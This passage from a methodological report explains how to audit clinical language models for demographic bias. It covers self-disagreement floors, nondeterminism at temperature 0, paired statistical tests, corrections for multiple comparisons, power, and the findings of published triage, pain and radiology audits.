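A coin toss would have a floor of 50%, so Llama's choice between high and lower urgency was not far from random on these cases. Mistral's referral decision never changed, while Phi-3 mini's changed in 44% of comparisons. Size does not explain the differences, since the two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, had the lowest and highest floors. Each model ran at its own default settings, which affect the floor, so the table can't be used to rank the models themselves. It does show that a floor measured for one model or action can be several times too high or too low for another.

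The 8.7% also came entirely from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and action. Haiku gave the same answer in all ten runs for the other 75. The researchers chose the mix of cases, and a set with more borderline ones would have produced a higher floor. In an earlier run with four cases, the floor was 13.6%, and two of the six actions seemed never to change.

Sixteen cases are still few, and the confidence intervals run from 6% to 30% for drug caution and from 0% to 7% for intensive care. The difference between the two actions is fairly secure (15.7 percentage points, with an interval from 5 to 27), but the eightfold ratio is not. Drug caution is also a doubtful measure, because the prompt gave the model no criteria for it. The model may have interpreted a vague question differently each time, which is a fault in the question as much as in the model. Excluding drug caution, Haiku's floor is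 6.8%.

### Why answers change, even at temperature 0

The main source of variation is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature. Suppose the answer is a single token, and at T = 1 "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. The floor is then 42%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.845 and 0.155, and the floor falls to 26%. Temperature 0 means that the software always takes the token with the highest score, which ought to remove the variation completely.

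Self-disagreement nearly disappeared at temperature 0 when the models ran on a computer that the researchers controlled. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the four small open models five more times at this setting, and three of them gave identical answers throughout. Phi-3 mini's floor, the rate at which it disagreed with itself, fell from 23.8% to 2.7% on the 15 cases with complete data. But gpt-oss-20b, which they reached through the hosting company Groq, still disagreed with itself in 22 of 960 comparisons (2.3%), down from about 10% at temperature 1.

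The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions for each request. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. A patient's triage level could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server.

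Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, and a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

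In the companion study, Bellibatlu and colleagues reproduced the effect with clinical prompts on their own computer. When the server handled one request at a time, each of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting produced the same text in all 20 repetitions at temperature 0. When other requests shared the server, the text varied for 4 of the 12. For one triage prompt, the wording changed but the recommended action did not, so counting changed texts would have overstated how unstable the decision was.

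A model's output can also change with the hardware it runs on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found different outputs at temperature 0 on different types and numbers of graphics chips, with much less variation when the chips used higher-precision numbers. Fixing the seed does not solve this, because a seed controls only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding matters most where the model is undecided, for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and is negligible near 0 or 1.

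Young and Matthews checked for this variation in their triage audit by giving Gemini 3 Flash 500 cases twice at temperature 0. The urgency level changed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs, or 0.4%. That is reassuring for Gemini, although the main runs used a different provider. It is weak evidence about DeepSeek or Mistral, because models vary widely in how often they disagree with themselves.

### What temperature 0 and voting can hide

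An auditor cannot always set the temperature to 0. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, says in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts sampling settings. In the developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message showing that GPT-5-nano accepts only the default temperature of 1.

Even where temperature 0 is available, it may be the wrong setting. If a hospital's system samples its answers, an audit at temperature 0 doesn't test the system as patients will encounter it. In the earlier example, the plan for chest pain lacks an electrocardiogram in 10% of runs for a man and 30% for a woman. If a single token decides whether the plan includes the test, both plans will always include it at temperature 0, and the difference between the patients disappears. Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a difference. A descriptor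 that moves an answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 hardly matters when the model samples, but at temperature 0 it changes the answer every time.

The other remedy is majority voting, in which the researcher runs each case several times and keeps the most common answer. For Haiku, voting over three runs lowered the floor from 8.7% to 6.3%, and voting over five lowered it to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (confidence interval 18% to 64%). For the four small models, the reduction ranged from 8% to 47%.

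Voting removes so little because it works badly when the model is close to evenly split, which is also when it disagrees with itself most. If a model takes an action in 10% of runs, a vote over five runs reduces the floor from 18% to about 2%. If it takes the action in 40% of runs, the floor only falls from 48% to 43%, and at 50% it does not fall. In 11 of Haiku's 21 unstable combinations, it took the action in between 30% and 70% of runs.

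A vote also changes the size of the group effect. With five runs, the electrocardiogram would be missing from the voted answer about 1% of the time for the man and 16% for the woman, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. A hospital that takes a vote should audit the vote. For a hospital that uses the first answer, an audit of votes would understate both the omissions and, in this example, the difference between the patients.

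### A pilot result that needed a null arm

Before measuring the floor properly, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a pilot on four cases, with one run for each descriptor. Each case had six actions, so each comparison with the reference patient covered 24 answers. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of them. On its own, this looks like a first sign of bias.

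The pilot also had a null arm, in which the researchers reran the reference description unchanged, and 5 of the 24 answers differed. The descriptor that changed 6 answers therefore changed only one more than the rerun did. The other descriptors changed between 0 and 4, and adding an irrelevant detail about eye colour changed 2. With only four cases, no statistical test could have found an effect or ruled one out.

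Even the null arm was faulty. The model had at first refused the prescribing step for the reference patient, so the researchers added an explanation that the cases were invented, which the other arms did not get. The extra wording could therefore have caused differences in the two prescribing actions, and this affects both the 5 and the 6. One of those actions, drug caution, had flipped in three of the four cases for the Black woman on Medicaid, and also for a patient with limited English. The researchers discarded both results. They have not rerun the pilot with matching prompts, so it is not evidence for or against a group effect.

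### Reporting a flip rate

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend four steps to anyone who publishes a flip rate:

1. Run every descriptor several times on the same cases, in random order, and keep everything else the same.
2. Report the floor for each action separately.
3. Show each flip rate beside the floors for both descriptors, and use a signed test to look for an overall direction.
4. State the model's settings, and use the same settings as the system that patients will meet.

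The researchers measured floors for only one descriptor, so their data do not yet satisfy the third step, and they make no claim about any group. Repetition is also expensive. Ten runs of 16 cases took 800 calls to the model for a single descriptor, and the cost recurs because companies can update a hosted model without changing its name. The researchers point out that hospitals serving many Medicaid patients and people with limited English are among those least able to pay for this.

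Aljohani and colleagues took a simpler precaution in their audit of children's triage. They repeated the runs before testing for bias, found that one model, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave consistent predictions only 3.72% of the time, and dropped it from the analysis. Dropping it kept noise out of their bias results but left open whether the model treats groups differently. An unstable model can still treat groups differently, and a signed test over enough cases could have detected this.

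## Statistical tests for a group difference in errors

The choice of statistical test can determine whether the same set of answers counts as evidence of a group difference. In a hypothetical audit, a model writes treatment plans for 400 cases, each in two versions. The reference version describes the patient as a white man, and the other as a Black woman. The model runs once on each version, and a grader marks whether each plan contains an error.

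| | Error for the woman | No error for the woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error for the man** | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| **No error for the man** | 30 | 320 | 350 |
| **Total** | 66 | 334 | 400 |

The error rates are 12.5% for the man and 16.5% for the woman.

### Comparing pairs instead of totals

An unpaired test treats the plans as two separate samples of 400 patients. It divides the difference of 4 percentage points by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample to another:

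z = 0.04 / √(0.145 × 0.855 × 2/400) = 0.04 / 0.0249 = 1.61

where 0.145 is the error rate for both versions combined. The p-value is 0.11, which is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the model were equally likely to err for both patients. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the audit has found nothing.

But the samples are not separate. Some cases are hard whoever the patient is, and the model erred on both versions of 36 of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through the same situation for two models that answer the same questions. The variance of the difference is

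[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

where A and B are the scores on the two versions and n is the number of cases. Cases that are hard in both versions make the covariance positive, which reduces the standard error, here from 2.5 points to 1.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference narrows from between −0.9 and 8.9 points to between 0.8 and 7.2.

McNemar's test reaches a similar result by ignoring the 356 cases in which both plans were right or both were wrong. The other 44 are discordant pairs, in which only one plan contained an error. If the description of the patient makes no difference, each discordant pair is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The actual split was 14 to 30. The probability of a split at least this uneven in 44 tosses is

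p = 2 × Σ C(44, x) / 2⁴⁴ = 0.023

where the sum runs over x from 0 to 14 and C(44, x) is the number of ways to choose x pairs out of 44. The same 800 plans now show a significant difference.

This exact version of the test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. With the threshold at 5%, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0%. The mid-p version, which counts the observed split at half weight, averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which gives a p-value of 0.016 in the running example.

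A small p-value here shows that the edit to the text matters, but not necessarily that the patient's group does. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They recommend testing whether the group edit moves each answer further, on average, than a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text. If the paraphrases accidentally change the meaning, this test becomes too strict, so a null result means only that the group edit had no more effect than rewording. General sensitivity to wording affects tests that count changed answers the most. It is a less likely explanation for a lopsided split such as 14 to 30, although a particular name or phrase could still push answers in one direction.

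### Seven comparisons instead of one

Suppose the audit covered four races and two sexes, so the researcher compared seven other patients with the white man, and 0.023 was the smallest of the seven p-values. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%. Tests that share reference answers are correlated, which lowers this chance, but not to 5%. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated all six comparisons between four equally good models on shared questions, and at least one comparison was significant 19% of the time, against 26.5% for six independent tests.

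Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Here 7 × 0.023 = 0.16, so the procedure stops at the first step and the finding is no longer significant. Using the mid-p value doesn't change this, since 7 × 0.016 = 0.11. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, the correction raised one p-value from 0.015 to 0.103.

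Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged comparisons, rather than the chance of any false positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/m. It then flags that comparison and every one with a smaller p-value. For seven tests, the first threshold is 0.007 and the fourth is 0.029. With no other small p-values, 0.023 fails this test too. But if three other comparisons had p-values between 0.023 and 0.028, the procedure would flag all four, while Holm's would flag none.

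That makes it useful for screening, when the auditor will follow up each flagged group with new cases. Relying on it for a final conclusion is riskier, because all seven comparisons use the same answers for the white man, and an unlucky set of those answers could produce all four results. For comparisons that share a reference, Bellibatlu and colleagues specify a stricter variant, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure.

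The choice of which tests to correct together matters as much as the formula. Young and Matthews applied Holm's correction to the seven patient identities separately for each model setting, set of cases, type of cue and outcome, and six differences remained significant. When they controlled the false discovery rate over all 1,386 comparisons in the study, none were. The narrow correction suits a hospital that uses one of those models, and the broad one suits a claim about language models in general. An auditor could report the p-value of 0.023 for the Black woman without correction only if they had named that comparison in advance as the main question, rather than picking it out of seven results.

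Another option is to first run one overall test of whether any of the eight versions differs from the rest, and to compare pairs only if it detects a difference. Mandujano Reyes recommends this order for comparing models. In the simulation, the overall test had a false positive rate of 5.2%.

### The case is the unit of analysis

Running each version several times gives a better estimate of the model's behaviour, but it also makes it easy to commit the serious mistake of counting each repeat as a separate pair. Suppose the researcher runs each version ten times at temperature 0 and the model repeats every answer exactly. The split of 14 to 30 becomes 140 to 300. McNemar's test on these 440 pairs gives a p-value far below one in a billion, although the repeats contain no new information.

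A model's answers to the same case are not independent, so the sample size is the number of cases, not the number of calls to the model. Miller found the same problem in ordinary benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text. On one reading test, accounting for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

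The sign-flip permutation test treats each case as one observation by first averaging its runs. Let dᵢ be the model's error rate for the woman on case i minus its error rate for the man. If 4 of her 10 plans and 1 of his 10 contain an error, dᵢ is 0.3. If the description has no effect, dᵢ was just as likely to be −0.3. The researcher randomly flips the signs of the dᵢ many times and calculates the mean each time. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. With one run per version, using every possible pattern of signs instead of random flips gives the same p-value as McNemar's exact test.

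A study with too few cases can't reach significance on this test, and running the same cases more times doesn't help. Six cases have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64 = 0.031. Young and Matthews point out that no result from their six-case set could remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. That would take at least nine cases, and with nine, all the differences would have to be in the same direction.

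The random flips can also affect the conclusion. Young and Matthews at first drew 10,000 patterns from one random stream shared by all their comparisons. When they added another model, one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044, although its data had not changed. They then gave each comparison its own stream and 200,000 patterns.

A permutation test gives a p-value but not the size of the difference. A researcher can estimate the size with the cluster bootstrap, which draws 400 cases at random from the original 400, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher includes all runs of both versions for each case drawn and calculates the difference in error rates. After repeating the draw 10,000 times, the researcher takes the range of the middle 95% of results as the confidence interval. For the running example, this gives about the same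 interval as the formula, 0.8 to 7.2 points.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it also works for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the ratio of two error rates. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small samples. Bellibatlu and colleagues label their bootstrap intervals approximate when the intervals are based on about a dozen cases or fewer.

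### Group effects that cancel on average

All the tests so far concern the average effect, so they miss group effects that cancel out across cases. Suppose describing the patient as a Black woman raises the chance of an error from 30% to 50% in half the cases and lowers it from 50% to 30% in the other half. The average error rate is then 40% with or without that description.

A mixed-effects logistic regression can find such a pattern. In the form that *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) sets out, adapted to the running example, the model is

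logit(p) = β₀ + β₁G + uᵢ + vᵢG

Here p is the probability of an error on case i, logit(p) means ln[p/(1 − p)], and G is 0 for the man and 1 for the woman. β₀ sets the man's error rate on a typical case, and β₁ is the average group effect. The random intercept uᵢ lets difficulty vary between cases, and the random slope vᵢ lets the group effect vary between cases. The model treats the uᵢ and the vᵢ as draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates their standard deviations, σᵤ and σᵥ, from the data.

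A move from 30% to 50% is a change of 0.85 on the logit scale. In the example with cancelling effects, the group effect is therefore +0.85 in half the cases and −0.85 in the other half, so β₁ is 0 and σᵥ is 0.85. To test whether σᵥ is above 0, the researcher fits the model with and without vᵢ and uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether vᵢ improves the fit by more than chance would. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used this kind of comparison to test whether the effect of seeing a moral dilemma repeatedly varied between dilemmas. The standard p-value is somewhat too large because σᵥ, as a standard deviation, cannot be negative.

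This analysis needs repeated runs. With one run per version, the data are the four cells of the table. Because these must add up to 400, only three can vary freely, which is too few to estimate the model's four or more unknowns. With ten runs per version, chance alone would give the dᵢ a variance of about 0.046 in the example. The real effects add another 0.04, which is easy to detect with 400 cases.

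The random slope matters even if only the average group effect is of interest. A model with only a random intercept assumes that the group effect is the same in every case. If a few unusual cases produce most of the effect, that model will make β₁ look more precise than it is. The random intercept is also necessary. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of whether models give in to pressure from users, found that differences between test items accounted for about 45% of the variation that its other variables left unexplained.

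These models can fail without an obvious warning. When Mandujano Reyes fitted one to simulated right-or-wrong answers with weak clustering, the software estimated the variation between clusters as zero, although the simulation included some. An estimate of zero for σᵥ may therefore mean only that there are too few data to estimate it.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test makes no assumption about how difficulty varies. It divides the data into strata, compares the groups within each stratum, and combines the comparisons. In stratum k, let aₖ and bₖ be the number of the woman's plans with and without an error, cₖ and dₖ the same for the man, and nₖ the total. The combined odds ratio is

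OR = Σ (aₖdₖ/nₖ) / Σ (bₖcₖ/nₖ)

If each of the 400 cases is its own stratum, the cases with matching results drop out and the odds ratio is 30/14 = 2.1. As Fagerland and colleagues note, the test statistic is the square of McNemar's, (30 − 14)²/44 = 5.8. Within a given case, the odds of an error are thus about twice as high for the woman. The odds ratio from the totals is only 1.4, because mixing easy and hard cases moves it towards 1. An audit should therefore state which odds ratio it reports.

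The test does not need pairs. In the earlier example of case mix, the error rates of 3.6% and 6.0% differed only because group B had a larger share of complicated cases. With 1,000 patients per group, a plain comparison of these rates gives a p-value of 0.01, but stratifying by simple and complicated cases gives an odds ratio of exactly 1.

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, use the test to find exam questions with differential item functioning, meaning that candidates of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. For example, a mathematics question about sailing might be harder for candidates who have never seen a boat. Psychometricians sort candidates into strata by total score and compare the groups' answers to the question within each stratum. The test therefore doesn't flag a question merely because one group does worse on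 the whole exam.

In an audit of medical AI, cases replace exam questions and models replace candidates. For example, 30 models might each answer both versions of a chest pain case ten times. With each model as a stratum, the test shows whether the case is harder when the patient is a woman, even if the models differ greatly in ability. Repeating the test for every case shows which cases contribute to an overall difference, but adds one test per case to the correction for multiple testing.

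Matching on total scores, as examiners do, could hide the difference that the audit is meant to detect. If a model does worse for women on every case, its total score for women is also lower, and matching that score with a weaker model's score for men would remove the difference. Psychometricians have the same problem when most of an exam is unfair to one group. The test works best when the odds ratio is similar in every stratum, because opposite effects cancel, as they do in McNemar's test.

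### How many cases an audit needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference of a given size. For two independent groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases per group that gives 80% power at the 5% level is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 1.5% of one group's notes and 2.5% of another's contain a hallucination, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.03915/0.0001, or about 3,070 notes per group. If the result is the smallest of seven p-values and must stay significant after correction for multiple testing, the number rises to about 4,900. The hand count by Asgari and colleagues covered only 450 notes in total.

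Pairing greatly reduces the sample size an audit needs. To detect the difference between 12.5% and 16.5% with 80% power, an audit needs about 1,200 patients per group in separate samples, but only about 540 pairs if 11% of pairs are discordant, as in the running example. The 400 cases there gave a power of about 68%, so an identical audit would miss a real difference of this size about one time in three.

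Bellibatlu and colleagues discuss planning for an expected 25 discordant pairs, which would take about 230 cases here. They stress that this is not a power calculation. With 25 discordant pairs, the exact test is significant only if the pairs split 18 to 7 or more unevenly.

Running a model again on the same cases helps less than adding new cases. Miller calculates that, when question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. Repeats cannot reduce the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

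Using the model's answer probabilities can also increase power. If the probability of the right answer falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer stays the same and the flip rate may not change. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, tests on the shift in probabilities reliably detected moderate effects, while tests on the flip rate detected them little more often than their false positive rate. But some companies do not reveal these probabilities, and the probability of a single word means little for a long clinical note.

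### Showing that a difference is small

A p-value above 0.05 may mean that the groups are alike, or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. Suppose that in an audit of 40 cases, the model errs only for the man in one case and only for the woman in three. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.63. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference in error rates (woman minus man) runs from −3 to +13 percentage points, so the error rate could still be much higher for the woman.

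An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference between groups is too small to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. To reject this hypothesis, the researcher needs significant results from two one-sided tests, one in each direction. In practice, the researcher checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses a 5% level.

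In the 400-case example, this interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points. With a margin of 10 points, the two error rates count as equivalent, even though McNemar's test found a difference. The difference can be real and still smaller than 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, the auditor cannot claim equivalence. An auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can therefore largely determine the result.

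Young and Matthews used a margin of one point for pain ratings on a scale of 0 to 10, half the change that a study of patients with chronic pain had found clinically important. They acknowledge that this is generous for a comparison between groups, so they also report the smallest margin that would cover every difference they measured. This was 0.25 points for a set of 50 cases and 0.67 for their set of six. More audits should report this smallest margin, because it lets readers apply their own.

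Equivalence is also easy to show when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. In the 50-case set, 9 of the 17 model configurations offered the reference patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so the rate could hardly be higher for any other patient. For rare errors, the margin has to be small. With a margin of 5 points, a model that hallucinated in 1% of one group's notes and 5% of another's would count as equivalent, provided the sample was large enough. If the true rate is 2% in both groups, showing that they differ by less than one point requires about 3,360 notes per group.

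### Small groups that combine several attributes

In a paired audit, the researcher can write as many cases as necessary for any combination of race, sex and age, but real records may include very few patients from some combinations. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 5,000 patients with diabetes. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, 8 have fewer than ten patients.

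An error rate from six patients is nearly worthless on its own, but leaving the group out would mean that nobody checks it. Hierarchical shrinkage is a compromise that combines the group's own rate with what related groups suggest:

estimate = w × (group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (rate predicted from related groups)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ is how far the true rates of such groups typically lie from the prediction. Suppose the model erred on two of the six patients (33%), the prediction from related groups is 10%, and τ is 4 percentage points. Then σ² is 0.1 × 0.9/6 = 0.015, w is 0.10, and the estimate is 12%. With 620 patients and the same error rate, w would be 0.92 and the estimate 31%.

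Herlihy and colleagues use a regression with terms for each attribute and each combination of attributes, plus a penalty that shrinks terms with little support in the data. On the diabetes records and a set of speech recordings, its estimates were considerably more accurate than those made separately for each group, especially for small groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a hierarchical logistic regression.

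Shrinkage improves accuracy across many groups but can hide a real problem in one of them. If the model's true error rate is one third for Hispanic women over 80 and far lower in every related group, the estimate of 12% is far too low. An audit should therefore publish the raw count and a confidence interval beside the shrunken estimate, and treat a high raw rate as a reason to collect more cases.

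### Groups that nobody named in advance

An auditor may not think to check the group for which a model performs worst, which might be older patients who need an interpreter and have long records. To search for such groups, the auditor can train a second model, such as a decision tree, on a random half of the cases to predict from patients' attributes which outputs contain errors. The auditor then picks the group with the highest predicted error rate and tests its error rate in the other half.

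The held-out half is essential. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 groups by a single attribute and 180 by a pair. Even if the model's error rate is the same for every group, testing all 200 at the 5% level will flag about ten on average. The worst of these may have a high error rate in the data the researcher searched but an ordinary one in new data. If the researcher tests only one chosen group on the held-out half, the chance of a false positive is the usual 5%.

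This split is unnecessary when the list of groups is fixed in advance. In that case, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) calculates a p-value for each group by bootstrap, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the share of false flags. The paper recommends a two-stage procedure when there are infinitely many possible groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also controls the share of false flags, and can compare each group's disparity with a preset tolerance instead of zero.

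With the second model, case difficulty can also look like a group effect, because older patients, for example, tend to have more complicated illnesses. One safeguard is to train one predictor on the clinical facts alone and another on the clinical facts plus the patient's attributes, then compare them on the held-out cases. If adding the attributes does not improve the predictions, the researcher has found no evidence of a group effect. In a paired audit, the researcher can instead predict the difference dᵢ, which removes the difficulty that the two versions share.

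The final test has a smaller sample because it uses only the held-out cases. If the suspected group makes up 3% of 400 held-out cases, it contains only 12 patients, so a real problem could easily fail to reach significance. The search also cannot find groups defined by information missing from the records.

### Choosing a test

| Question | Method | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Do error rates differ between two versions of the same cases? | McNemar's test, preferably mid-p | Independent cases, one run per version |
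| Do they differ when each version has several runs? | Sign-flip permutation test on case averages | Independent cases; without an effect, each case's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative |
| How large is the difference? | Cluster bootstrap over cases | Independent cases, and more than about a dozen of them |
| Does the group matter more than ordinary rewording? | Paired test against matched paraphrases | Paraphrases keep the meaning |
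| Does the group effect vary or cancel between cases? | Mixed-effects logistic regression with a random slope | Several runs per version, roughly normal effects |
| Do groups differ among comparable cases? | Mantel-Haenszel test | Strata capture the relevant differences, and the odds ratio is similar in each |
| Which of several comparisons hold up, with little risk of any false positive? | Holm's correction | Valid p-values, and a set of comparisons fixed in advance |
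| Which of many groups deserve a follow-up? | Benjamini-Hochberg procedure | Independent or positively correlated tests |
| Is the difference too small to matter? | Equivalence test | A margin fixed in advance |
| What is the error rate in a very small group? | Hierarchical shrinkage | The group resembles related groups |
| Is there a group that nobody thought of? | Error-predicting model, then a test on held-out cases | Records contain the relevant attributes, and the search never uses the held-out cases |

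## What paired tests have found, and why they disagree

Researchers have run paired tests on dozens of clinical language models, and their conclusions conflict. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, calls demographic biases in these models "pervasive". In November 2026, Young and Matthews reported that they had detected no disadvantage for women or minority patients in pain assessments by 17 models. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers built their tests and what they counted.

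### How to build a paired test

The clinical text, which is the same in every version, has to leave the answer open. In a pilot for their pain audit, Young and Matthews asked four models to rate a patient's pain, but the case already included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of replies. A copied number doesn't vary with patient group, so this design would have made even a badly biased model look fair. Young and Matthews then replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a broken leg.

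Researchers must next decide how to indicate the patient's group. An explicit label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", leaves no doubt about the group. But clinical notes seldom introduce patients this way, and developers train models to take care with race and sex, so a label might produce an unusually guarded answer. A name is more typical of ordinary records, but it also suggests the patient's age, class and region.

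An audit that uses names therefore needs several for each group. When names were the only cue, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. This gap came mostly from one of the audit's two white male names. Gemma's average rating was 7.67 for Greg Baker, the lowest of all sixteen names, and 7.77 for Todd Walsh. The other groups averaged 0.13 points more than Greg Baker and only 0.01 more than Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so this explanation is tentative. Still, an audit with Greg Baker as its only white man could easily have reported the effect of one name as a bias against white men.

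A name and a label can also work in combination. In *EQUITRIAGE*, their audit of gender bias in triage, Young and Matthews changed both the patient's first name and the word for gender. When Gemini 3 Flash gave the two versions different levels, the woman got the less urgent one 1.34 times as often as the man. When they changed only the gender word, the ratio was 1.00. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.57, so the word alone produced much of the effect. An audit that changed only the label would have cleared Gemini. (Gemini's two sets of answers came through different providers, which may have contributed.)

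A researcher can rerun the identical descriptor as a control, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did, or add an irrelevant detail such as eye colour. Many audits also include a version with no descriptor, which is useful but easy to misread because any description can change a model's answers, as it did for GPT-5.4 in Vohra's test. The researcher should therefore also compare the labelled groups with each other.

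Some cases have no fair swap. Young and Matthews removed 4,577 obstetric visits before sampling cases for *EQUITRIAGE*, then left 22 more cases out of the pairs because they involved complaints such as ovarian or prostate problems. For the same reason, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) dropped 44 of 330 published cases, including those about breast disease, in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese models, used 19 cases with complaints, such as cough or headache, that have little to do with the patient's background.

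These exclusions make it easier to call any remaining difference an error. They also leave out conditions in which a wrong assumption about sex could do real harm, such as breast cancer in a man. The alternative is to keep a doubtful case and check whether removing it changes the conclusions. The pain audit included a patient with sickle cell disease, which in the United States is much more common among Black people, and its conclusions were the same without that case.

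### A changed word is not a changed patient

The usual justification for paired tests is counterfactual fairness, which Young and Matthews take from Kusner and colleagues. A decision is fair to a person by this definition if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. A paired test checks something narrower, because it changes one word and keeps everything else the same. If a white woman with chest pain had been Black instead, she might have lived elsewhere, seen other doctors, taken other drugs and arrived with a shorter record. The paired test is a proper experiment, but it manipulates only the text, so it measures the model's sensitivity to a word and not the effect of race or sex on a patient's care.

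A null result is therefore weak evidence about real patients. A positive result is also ambiguous, because the swapped word may have changed the answer for a reason other than group membership, as the name Greg Baker probably did. Some swaps produce patients a doctor would rarely meet. Horiuchi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own cases, and add that some differences in the answers could reflect how common a disease really is in a group.

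### Audits that scored answers as right or wrong

Few paired tests measure errors in the strict sense, because that requires a correct answer for every case. Horiuchi and colleagues could do so because they used 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* with known diagnoses. They wrote eight versions of each case, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then diagnosed the patient from either the images or a written description of them.

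The basic prompt asked the model for the most likely diagnosis, a second told it to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and a third, chain-of-thought prompt asked it to think step by step. Three runs of everything produced 123,552 responses. A diagnosis counted as correct if at least two of three radiologists accepted it.

Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models "exhibited racial and sex biases" because they found 14 significant differences in accuracy, ten by race and four by sex. However, they ran 288 tests, 216 for race and 72 for sex, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. At a 5% significance threshold, unbiased models would be expected to produce about as many significant differences by chance (14.4).

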